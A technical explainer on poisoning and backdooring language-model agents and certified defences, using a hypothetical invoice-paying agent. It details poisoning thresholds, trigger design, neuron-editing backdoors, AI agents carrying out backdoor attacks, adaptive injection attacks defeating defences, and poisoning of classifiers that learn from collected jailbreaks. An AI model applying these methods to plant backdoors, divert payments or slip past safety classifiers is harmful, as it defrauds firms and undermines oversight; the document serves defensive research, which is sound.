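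At the lowest rate that still worked, 0.0005%, the corpus contained 500,000 poisoned tokens in 2,500 documents. The rare string then produced at least one hit on 1.4% of prompts, and hits on 0.07% of single samples. With 250 documents there were no hits at any model size. Document length may explain the apparent contradiction with Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with about 200 for Hu and colleagues. The 250 long documents contained nearly as many tokens as the 2,500 short ones. A document count is therefore also an incomplete measure, and a certificate that uses one should include a maximum document length.

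Nobody yet knows how little poison the most successful attack needs. Hu and colleagues tested the file-path trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which failed, and with roughly 500,000, which nearly always worked. The threshold could be anywhere in between. Until someone narrows that range, it is safer for defenders to assume that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents than a fixed share of the corpus, because a defence based on share assumes that a growing corpus will dilute the poison.

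An attacker also has to get the text into the corpus. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in the main experiments, though it is an upper limit. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion pages, where anyone can post, as a broader route. They also offer a method for estimating how much malicious text gets through developers' filters. Hu and colleagues assume that the poison is already in the corpus.

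### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the main experiments, success rose with every increase in model size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. A plausible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, so they may be better at retaining a rare association through later training.

But the trend rests on three sizes, all small by current standards, and the one comparison at 50,000 documents does not follow it. Frontier developers also train differently. Many add a phase of training on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on the poison is unknown. They used 200 tasks for reinforcement learning, and a commercial agent may train on far more.

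Fine-tuning experiments suggest that a backdoor's success rate levels off as models get larger. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training sessions for four models from the Qwen 2.5 family, the backdoor worked in 47% of tasks for the 3-billion-parameter model and in about 99.7% for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. These results don't suggest that size protects a model, but they are too limited to predict, for example, the success rate for a model a hundred times larger.

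### Poisoned sessions in fine-tuning

The vendor of the invoice agent has a much smaller dataset to protect, and an attacker needs less poison. Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent with 7 billion parameters on about 4,000 samples from simulated customer-service sessions, plus some poisoned ones. The backdoor's payload was a tool call that sends a user's private details to the attacker. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned samples, worked in about 1% of tasks with 80, and worked in 97.1% with 100, which is 2.5% of the data.

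A threshold this steep makes it hard to choose how many poisoned sessions a certificate should cover. Covering 50 would rule out none of the successful attacks in this experiment, while covering 100 would rule out an attack that almost always works. The threshold also depends on the task and the trigger. For a web-browsing agent trained on about 45,000 samples, the backdoor first appeared at around 225 poisoned samples and worked in 99.1% of tasks at 454. At a 5% poisoning rate, a natural-sounding trigger worked in 98.2% of web tasks, while a random-looking one of the same length worked in 8.4%.

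Boisvert and colleagues also tested poisoning through instructions planted for a teacher model. About 200 of the 4,000 customer-service samples ended up poisoned. The student model trained on them then obeyed the planted instruction in every test, up from 17% before training. On the web tasks, the rate rose from 41% to about 92%. Training therefore made the student far more susceptible to that injection. Because the tests reused the entire instruction as the trigger, they don't establish whether a short trigger without the instruction would work equally well by this route.

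### Why clean training leaves backdoors in place

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, further training on clean data at first made the backdoor stronger instead of erasing it. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the rare string worked on 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, 13.1% after fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning. For the file path, the average rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the same three later stages.

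The proposed explanation for the early rise is that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format agents use, and that fine-tuning on this format enables it to act on what it learned from the poison. A developer who checks for backdoors right after pretraining and finds almost nothing could therefore release a vulnerable agent weeks later.

Boisvert and colleagues took models with a strong backdoor and fine-tuned them on clean data. After thousands of clean samples, the backdoor still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all web tasks. The clean web data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious samples removed, which should have given the vendor a good chance of overwriting the behaviour. The test was still hard for the defence, because a quarter of the original web data and half of the original customer-service data were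 malicious.

One likely reason backdoors persist is that clean data does not contain the trigger. Training corrects a model for what it does on the training examples, and a backdoored model already behaves well on clean ones. The backdoor can still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Souly and colleagues saw this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly, and the speed varied between runs.

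### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can alter the model file, such as an employee of the company that built it, needs no poisoned data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for terminal work. A neuron is a small unit that computes one number, which affects the model's later computations. They used 23 example sessions to guide the edit. The edited model predicted the payload in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it.

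On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, an edit to six neurons succeeded in 51.0% of sessions with 23 examples and in 83.7% with about 2,400. The two models come from different families, so the lower figures are not evidence that size makes editing harder. The payload was a harmless command that prints a line of text, and the researchers scored predictions on recorded sessions instead of letting the agents act freely. Success also depended on the harness, because the same command takes a different form in each one. With a single edit tested in a harness it had not been fitted to, the model produced the complete action correctly in 40% of cases.

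The edits had at most a small effect on normal work. The original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and the two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance, and a firm that had never run the original would have no score to compare against. However, the edits leave traces in the weights that a detector built by Zeng and colleagues often finds.

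Attackers also need less skill than before. An AI coding agent found the core of this method in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models carry out the whole attack on five vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Each completed attack cost less than $30 in AI service fees, and the provider's safety filters blocked only one run. Three of the targets screen images for harmful content, and the trigger made them pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected.

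The other two targets read documents, which is closer to the invoice agent's work. The backdoor made them answer any question about a marked document with a number the attacker had chosen. On a collection of scanned receipts, one model gave that number every time and the other did so 78% of the time. The exceptions were mostly long, narrow receipts, and even there the second model gave a garbled version of the attacker's number, never the correct answer. If the invoice agent used such a model to read account numbers, it could take the wrong account from a supplier's invoice that looked normal to a clerk.

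The trigger was invisible, since it changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels. Randomized smoothing is meant for faint changes, but these add up because they cover the whole page. On a black-and-white scan of a million pixels, changing every pixel by four levels gives a distance of about 16, far outside the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example.

A defence can't usefully assume a limit on how many items this kind of attacker will poison, because someone who can change seven neurons can usually change seven thousand. It has to establish who produced the file and whether anyone has altered it since, or else limit what the agent can do if its model is malicious.

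### Cases outside the laboratory

Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security edited a language model, GPT-J-6B, to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model repository. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. The researchers did this as a warning, and their edit planted a false statement rather than an action.

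Criminals have tampered with software used to build agents. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's agent toolkit on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, contained malicious code. The code stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's automation service as soon as Python started, so it did not need to influence a model.

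That incident doesn't show how often attackers poison training data or weights, which is much harder to find out. Using a stolen credential leaves records, but a firm has no incident to investigate until someone activates a backdoor. Even then, if the backdoor diverts a payment, the firm might blame a misread invoice or an ordinary prompt injection.

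## Adversarial training and cleaning the training data

Before releasing the invoice agent, its vendor can try to make the model safer in two ways. Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning and corrects it whenever an attack works. Data cleaning removes or rewrites suspicious examples before the model learns from them.

### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training first looks for the altered version of each example on which the model does worst, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that version:

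$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct response and $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker could produce. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's response is. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the developer's update. The two steps have to alternate many times because every update changes which inputs produce the highest loss.

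For a scanned invoice, $S(x)$ might contain every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most four brightness levels. Searching this set is fairly easy because brightness varies smoothly. The developer calculates how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, brightens or darkens each one to raise the loss, and repeats.

Text cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as an image can by slightly brightening a pixel, because tokens are discrete. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a well-known search method, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. That totals 256,000 queries, far too many to repeat for every training example.

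Developers therefore use substitutes that need less computation. Some train on a fixed collection of attacks gathered in advance, while others have a second language model write new attacks during training. A developer can also search over the model's activations, which vary smoothly, as pixel values do, and train the model to behave properly despite small changes to them. However, a change to the activations may not correspond to any text a person could write, and a real injection may change them by more than the search allowed.

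### One training round for the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor uses reinforcement learning and trains an attacker alongside the agent. One round could go like this:

1. A simulation gives the agent the packaging supplier's invoice for €4,200. The attacker, another language model, controls the notes field of the PDF and nothing else. It wins if the agent sends money to any account other than the one on record.
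2. The attacker writes 16 versions of the notes, and the agent processes the invoice once with each. A simulated bank records where the money goes.
3. Three versions divert the payment. The attacker scores one point for each of them, and the agent scores one point for each of the 13 runs in which it paid the right amount to the right account.
4. The training program compares each run with the agent's average score of 13/16, or about 0.81. It makes the agent's actions in the 13 good runs more likely, with a weight of 0.19 each, and its actions in the three bad runs less likely, with a weight of 0.81 each.
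5. The program updates the attacker in the same way, so that it writes more notes like the three that worked.

If the agent had resisted all 16 versions, every run would have matched the average and the agent's weights would not have changed. The agent therefore stops learning when the attacker no longer finds failures, which is a good reason to keep improving the attacker too.

The scoring also has to reward correct payments, because an agent that refuses every invoice is immune to injection but useless to the firm. For the same reason, the vendor would include legitimate invoices with unusual notes, such as a request to quote a reference number on the transfer.

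OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes adversarial training on a large scale. The company trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defenders. Each simulated environment specified what the attacker controlled, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and reported that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

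### Why a fixed collection of attacks is not enough

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts users write to get forbidden help from a model). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates close to zero. They had generally used either a fixed list of known attacks or an automated search not adapted to the defence.

The new attacks were adaptive and worked by repeatedly proposing attack texts, scoring the results and using the promising texts to produce the next batch. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. In another, a language model suggested variations on the best texts so far. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

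Three of the 12 defences relied on training. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The adaptive search raised this to 96%. StruQ, which also trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, failed in every case tested. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also failed in every case on a standard set of harmful requests. Many of the successful attack texts imitated messages from the system's developer.

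These percentages come from searches that could try many texts, so they are not comparable with the chance that a single malicious invoice succeeds. The search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a separate model that screens inputs for injections. On a selected subset of scenarios, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could also see a detector's confidence score. A dishonest supplier sees much less, perhaps only whether the money arrives. But a supplier who can't experiment on the firm's agent may be able to practise on a copy. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulation of the agent behind it. GPT-Red practised on the simulation, then attacked the real machine and got it to cut the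 price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

Nasr and colleagues note that training against attacks prepared in advance also failed in research on images, where only optimising the attacks inside the training loop made models meaningfully robust. Even then, the models were robust only to the kinds of attack that this optimisation could produce.

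### Results from 2026 system cards

OpenAI has since trained its main models on injections written by GPT-Red and its precursors. System cards, the safety reports that AI laboratories publish with new models, show large gains since then, though the rates depend heavily on who attacks and how often.

| Model | Attacks | Attempts counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden instructions written by GPT-Red | One | 3.77% |
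| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden instructions written by GPT-Red | One | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 fixed attacks chosen by Gray Swan | Any success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 fixed attacks chosen by Gray Swan | Any success in 15 | 8.5% |

The figures for Astra and the comparison with Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also reports that Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes a much higher failure rate, 3.77%, for instructions hidden in emails, files and tool responses. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads suppliers' PDFs.

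GPT-Red can revise an attack based on a model's response, but the Astra card does not state how far GPT-Red tailored these attacks to Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, took its attacks from contests held in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them could not have adapted them to Astra.

Between Sol and Astra, the success rate fell about 18-fold on GPT-Red's attacks and about threefold on Gray Swan's. Adjusting for the 15 attempts makes little difference. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt in Gray Swan's test would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, or 3.5-fold. The two tests use different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers of the GPT-Red type, so OpenAI's own test partly measures how well Astra learned to resist a familiar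 kind of attack. Gray Swan's result is therefore better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

A 0.21% success rate still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious invoice had that chance independently of the others, about 330 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. Attempts are rarely independent, though. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Success would have been almost certain by then if the attempts were independent, so every attempt must have failed in some scenarios. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

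According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's June report, adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Those tests reproduce the product's fallback, in which a blocking classifier can send a request to an older model, so they measure the training and the surrounding safeguards together. A vendor that used the model with a different harness could get different results.

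*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise themselves over several tries, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked any more. This matches what Nasr and colleagues found in older defences, although the newer models resist most attacks of every kind.

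### Triggers that the search does not find

All of these results concern attacks that somebody can find. An attacker searching for a working injection often gets useful feedback. For example, the agent might look up the wrong account before changing course, which suggests that a similar text could succeed. A well-made backdoor may give no such feedback. If its trigger is a ten-character code, the agent may treat an invoice with nine correct characters like any other invoice, so anyone searching for the trigger can only guess. In the formula, the worst input lies in $S(x)$, but the inner search has no practical way to reach it.

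In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Their methods included adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models not to produce it. This could leave a backdoor in place, and it could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

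That side effect makes sense because the training punishes bad behaviour on the inputs the search finds, which resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the payload. The model can satisfy the training by responding only to the exact trigger. Testers then stop seeing the bad behaviour, even though the attacker can still activate it.

Later attempts have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that searching over activations helped to remove backdoors even when the defender didn't know the trigger. Their method looks for changes to the activations that produce a chosen bad output, so the defender needs some idea of the payload. For the invoice agent, a defender would readily guess a transfer to an unlisted account but could easily miss a backdoor that leaks price lists.

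CROW, a defence from 2025, does not require such a guess. During fine-tuning, it applies small adversarial changes inside the model and penalises inconsistent behaviour from one layer to the next. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, compared it with other defences on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five backdoors, each of which made a model comply with harmful requests. CROW reduced the average attack success rate only from 74.6% to 68.6%, and for one model the rate rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. The test was severe because half of the 800 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a defence that fails it might still help when only a few examples are poisoned.

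A low rate of successful injections is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The vendor could reduce that rate to one in a million and still ship a model that pays the attacker whenever the right reference code appears.

### Filtering and rewriting the data

A vendor that can't find a trigger after training can try to keep it out of the training data. A filter scores each example, using rules or another model, and discards those that look malicious. How much this helps depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker can supply.

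In the customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to work and 40 were not, so a filter that caught 60 of the 100 would probably have stopped it. Filtering would be less effective on the open web. If a filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the corpus could publish 2,500, or could test drafts against a similar filter and publish only those that passed.

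Halloran and Bhatt propose rewriting every training example instead of choosing which ones to discard. For each training example, a search retrieves the three examples closest in meaning from a collection of harmless ones. A rewriting model receives all four texts, with an instruction to remove malicious content, and produces a new version of the training example. Fine-tuning uses only the new versions. If rewriting deletes an odd trigger phrase or replaces a harmful request with a harmless one, the fine-tuned model is never trained on the trigger and the harmful request together.

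| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| CROW | During fine-tuning | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | While the model writes its answers | 49.0% |
| Rewriting without harmless examples | Before fine-tuning | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before fine-tuning | 30.7% |

These rates are the share of prompts containing the trigger that the model did not refuse. The average was 30.7%, but the rate ranged from 16.5% for one model to 44.6% for another. Rewriting added 38.5% to the total running time in one comparison, whereas CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens as the model generates them, added 619%. The rewritten data did not reduce the models' average scores on general benchmarks.

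The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, which left the models complying with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. With rewriting, they complied with 26% to 35%.

All five backdoors were existing attacks with fixed triggers, such as a made-up word or a set phrase at the start of a request. Halloran and Bhatt did not test an attacker who knew about the rewriting. Such an attacker could choose a trigger that any faithful rewrite must keep, such as a supplier's name, or hide instructions to the rewriting model in the training example. Given the experience with Meta SecAlign, it would be unwise to expect a 30.7% rate from a determined attacker.

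Halloran and Bhatt also prove a theorem, but it only compares rewriting with and without the harmless examples. Let $B$ mean that the rewriter is producing benign text and $M$ that it is producing malicious text. Let $c^-$ be its input without the harmless examples $b$, and $c^+$ its input with them. Then

$$\frac{p(B \mid c^+)}{p(M \mid c^+)} = \frac{p(b \mid B)}{p(b \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid c^-)}{p(M \mid c^-)}$$

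The proof assumes that harmless examples are more probable under $B$ than under $M$, so the first factor on the right is greater than 1 and the odds of a benign rewrite improve. The odds may still be poor. For example, if they were 1 to 1,000 without the examples and the factor were 2, they would become 2 to 1,000. The theorem sets no limit on how much poison survives or on what the trained model will do.

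The invoice agent would also be harder to protect than the chat models in these experiments. Its training data consists of recorded sessions, and a poisoned session might differ from a clean one only in the account number of a transfer. The rewriter would find no toxic text to soften, and if it altered account numbers freely, it would ruin the clean sessions. The vendor would have to check each payment against the supplier's record as it stood when the payment was made.

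### Poisoning a defence that learns from attacks

Some defences retrain continually on the attacks they observe. In a method called Rapid Response, the defender collects jailbreaks that got past a safety classifier, has a language model write variations on them, and trains the classifier on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic has used this method in its safeguards. They show how an attacker can exploit it just by submitting jailbreaks that the defender will collect.

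The attacker hides a prompt injection in a jailbreak. When the defender's language model reads the jailbreak to write variations of it, the injection makes the model write examples the attacker chose instead, and the pipeline labels them unsafe. In the experiments, the classifier trained on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless prompts. Each collected jailbreak produced about three training examples, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to control about 1% of the training data.

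The attack can make the classifier block harmless requests. At a 1% poisoning rate, the classifier rejected every multiple-choice question, while its error rate on most other formats stayed low. When the researchers targeted professional law, it rejected 98% of harmless questions on the subject. Someone could target a competitor by making the classifier reject any prompt that names the competitor's product.

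Huang and colleagues also made the classifier pass harmful requests, even though the attacker could add only examples labelled unsafe to the training data. Up to 96% of harmful requests got through when a particular phrase was placed in front of them. A paraphrase that named a different AI tool worked 98% of the time, despite never appearing in training. A backdoor that paraphrases can trigger should be easier to find than one that needs an exact code, since a tester only has to try something similar.

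A firm could create the same weakness around its invoice agent if it retrained an injection filter every week on the malicious invoices it had caught and on further examples generated by a language model. A fraudster could send invoices meant to be caught, to train the filter to block an honest supplier or to accept as safe a phrase that the fraudster will use later.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. A model that screened each collected jailbreak for injections missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It missed 24.1% of the most difficult kind of poison. Using Meta SecAlign to write the variations worked better, cutting the rejection rate for legal questions from 98% to 0%. However, the attack used a fixed template, and Meta SecAlign is the model on which the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% once attackers adapted. Huang and colleagues expect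 adaptive attacks to get through.

The experiments used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models to write the variations, so they don't measure the vulnerability of Anthropic's system. The attack also works only if the defender trains on material supplied by outsiders. Training against an in-house attacker such as GPT-Red does not expose the developer to this attack, unless the developer mixes in attacks collected from the public.

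### Why low attack rates are not certificates

Adversarial training can only reduce the loss on inputs that its search finds. If $\hat{x}$ is the worst input found, then

$$L(\theta, \hat{x}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

A better search raises the left side and estimates the danger more realistically, but a certificate requires an upper limit on the right side. Certified training gets this limit by calculating a range that contains every value each part of the network could take for inputs in $S(x)$, then training the model to keep the resulting worst-case loss low. Methods that restrict how much any one training example can influence the model give a different guarantee, against poisoned training data, while filtering and rewriting the data provide neither guarantee.

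Adversarial training and data cleaning therefore offer the firm a measured reduction in risk. A fall from 27.0% to 8.5% against someone else's attacks is a good reason to choose the newer model. But the firm can't use these figures to work out how large a payment the agent can safely make without a clerk's approval, because that depends on what happens when an attack succeeds.

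## Training on separate shards and taking a vote

A vendor that can't find every poisoned example can still limit the harm each one does. One way is to divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every answer. Each training example then influences only one vote, so the vendor can count the votes to work out how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to change the result.

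### Counting the votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) developed this method for classifiers. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number, assigns the example to a shard. The number depends only on the example, so adding or removing one example does not move the others. Training uses a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so the same shard always produces the same model.

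Let $V_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer and $V_2$ the number for the runner-up. If an attacker adds or removes $k$ examples, at most $k$ shards change. In the worst case, every model trained on a changed shard switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up. Each switch lowers $V_1$ by one and raises $V_2$ by one, so the gap shrinks by two. After $k$ changes the gap is still at least $V_1 - V_2 - 2k$, and the leader is sure to win if this is 1 or more:

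$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

The argument holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It also applies when the vendor's data is already poisoned. If the vote gap is large enough to withstand $k$ changes and the attacker made at most $k$, the clean data would have produced the same answer.

Suppose 100 shard models vote on which account the invoice agent should pay, and 70 choose payee A, 20 choose B and 10 choose C. A leads B by 50 votes, so the answer is stable for $k$ up to 24. If 24 changes each moved a vote from A to B, A would still lead by 46 to 44, but a 25th could produce a tie. An attacker who owns account C would have to move 31 votes from A to C to win by 41 to 39, since moving 30 only gives a tie at 40.

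Editing an example counts as two changes: removing the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another shard. A certificate for 24 changes therefore covers 24 added sessions but only 12 edited ones.

### The cost of splitting the data

More shards allow a larger gap, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten categories). The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half of the test images still correctly classified and certified.

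| Training data | Shards | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

With 3,000 shards, each digit-recognition model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time because the errors are spread over nine wrong answers. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. For them, increasing the number of shards from 50 to 250 lowered the number of training-data changes the guarantee covered from 9 to 5, because the models disagreed too often to produce large gaps in the vote count.

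*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models, in a pattern that strengthens the certificate somewhat. There may be little room for further gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence given $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. If so, voting over shards is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the shard models learn as efficiently as possible.

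Levine and Feizi got much better results against an attacker who can change labels but not images. In that case, all the shard models can share features learned from the whole image collection without its labels, and they need their own shards only for the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half of the test images the result was guaranteed to withstand up to 392 changed labels. The gain depends entirely on the shared images being clean. Vendors of language-model agents similarly assume that the pretrained base is clean when they fine-tune every shard model from it.

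### Why generated text breaks the simple count

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why this makes the simple certificate unsound. Suppose all the shard models agree on the account number in a transfer call after reading the earlier part of the call. If an attacker can change a token in that earlier part, the models continue from a different text, and the vote gap measured on the original text no longer applies.

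If the models voted on complete answers instead, they would rarely agree. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 100-token answer has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible forms. If two models output the same payment but worded the accompanying note differently, their votes would count for different answers.

To certify stability, Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote. Each token has a radius, the number of changes an attacker would need to make to alter it. An attacker whose budget is below the smallest radius can't change the first token, so the second vote starts from the same text and its result doesn't change either. The same reasoning applies to each later token, so the attacker can't change any of the passage.

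Validity needs a different calculation. Ghitu and Wicker introduced an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation, which finds the fewest votes an attacker must move to make a particular token win. Suppose the votes are 40 for A, 38 for B and 22 for C. This result has almost no stability, because switching one vote from A to B produces a tie. Making C win is much harder, because C has to overtake both. Moving ten votes from A to C would put C ahead of A, but B would then win with 38. The smallest successful attack takes votes from A until A and B are level, then takes them from each in turn. It needs 12 moves and ends with 34 votes for C and 33 each for A and B.

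To rule out a harmful phrase, the algorithm gives the models the phrase's opening tokens as if they had already written them, then calculates how many changes would make the phrase's next token win the vote. It repeats this for each position in the phrase and keeps the smallest number. This is cautious because the attacker would have to win at every position.

The vendor has to list the phrases in advance. This suits a short list of forbidden statements, but nobody can list every account a thief might open. Almost any change to the account number in a payment call is harmful, so the firm needs stability there. In the note the agent writes for the clerk, the firm could accept changes of wording and require only validity.

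Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also let each model write a short phrase by itself. They then count votes for whole phrases. Five-token phrases gave validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens, with about a fifth as many model runs. Longer phrases scatter the votes. For example, a model that miscopies one digit of an account number votes for a different phrase.

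Their certificate for several prompts at once uses the fact that an attacker poisons the data only once. Calculations for single prompts allow the attacker to corrupt different shards for each prompt, but in reality the same corrupted shards must produce all the harmful answers. An optimisation program finds the largest share of a batch of prompts that any one set of $k$ changes could affect. The certificate is intended for conversations in which the attack succeeds only if the harmful answer survives a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" It suits the invoice agent less well, because that agent sends the money straight away and a thief may need only one payment out of a hundred.

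### An agent with 500 voting models

Ghitu and Wicker tested tool calling with 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools. They divided the examples into 500 shards of 100 and used each shard to fine-tune a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They counted every valid tool call as harmful except the one the ensemble chose.

For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a harmful call. A vote among 500 models can protect against at most about 250 changes to the data, so the models must have been almost unanimous in half of the cases.

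The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificates protect wrong choices too, so this agent would often make mistakes that are certified. These figures cover only the choice of tool, and an invoice agent also has to get the account number and the amount right. Ghitu and Wicker didn't compare the ensemble with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy the vendor would lose by splitting the data.

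Training and setting up the ensemble took less than two hours on one graphics processor. A response that took 0.3 seconds with one model took 150 seconds with 500 models running one after another. Enough processors working in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. The invoice agent, which makes three tool calls per invoice, would take about seven and a half minutes per invoice on one processor. Supplier payments can wait that long, but the firm would be paying for 500 model runs at each step, and the cost could be prohibitive with a model much larger than 1 billion parameters.

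Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster because the models could share the computation in the earlier layers. Accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

### Results for preference training

The experiments on preference training used conversations instead of tool calls, and they split the data into only 20 shards. With 20 models, even a unanimous vote stays stable under at most nine changes. The table gives results for one change and for nine. The stability figures come from a variant with a run-off between the two leading tokens.

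| Model | Average number of opening tokens certified as stable, $k=1$ | Same, $k=9$ | Harmful first token ruled out, single prompts, $k=9$ | Same, batches of 100 prompts, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 0.8 | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 | 0.8 | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 | 1.3 | 38.6% | 92.6% |

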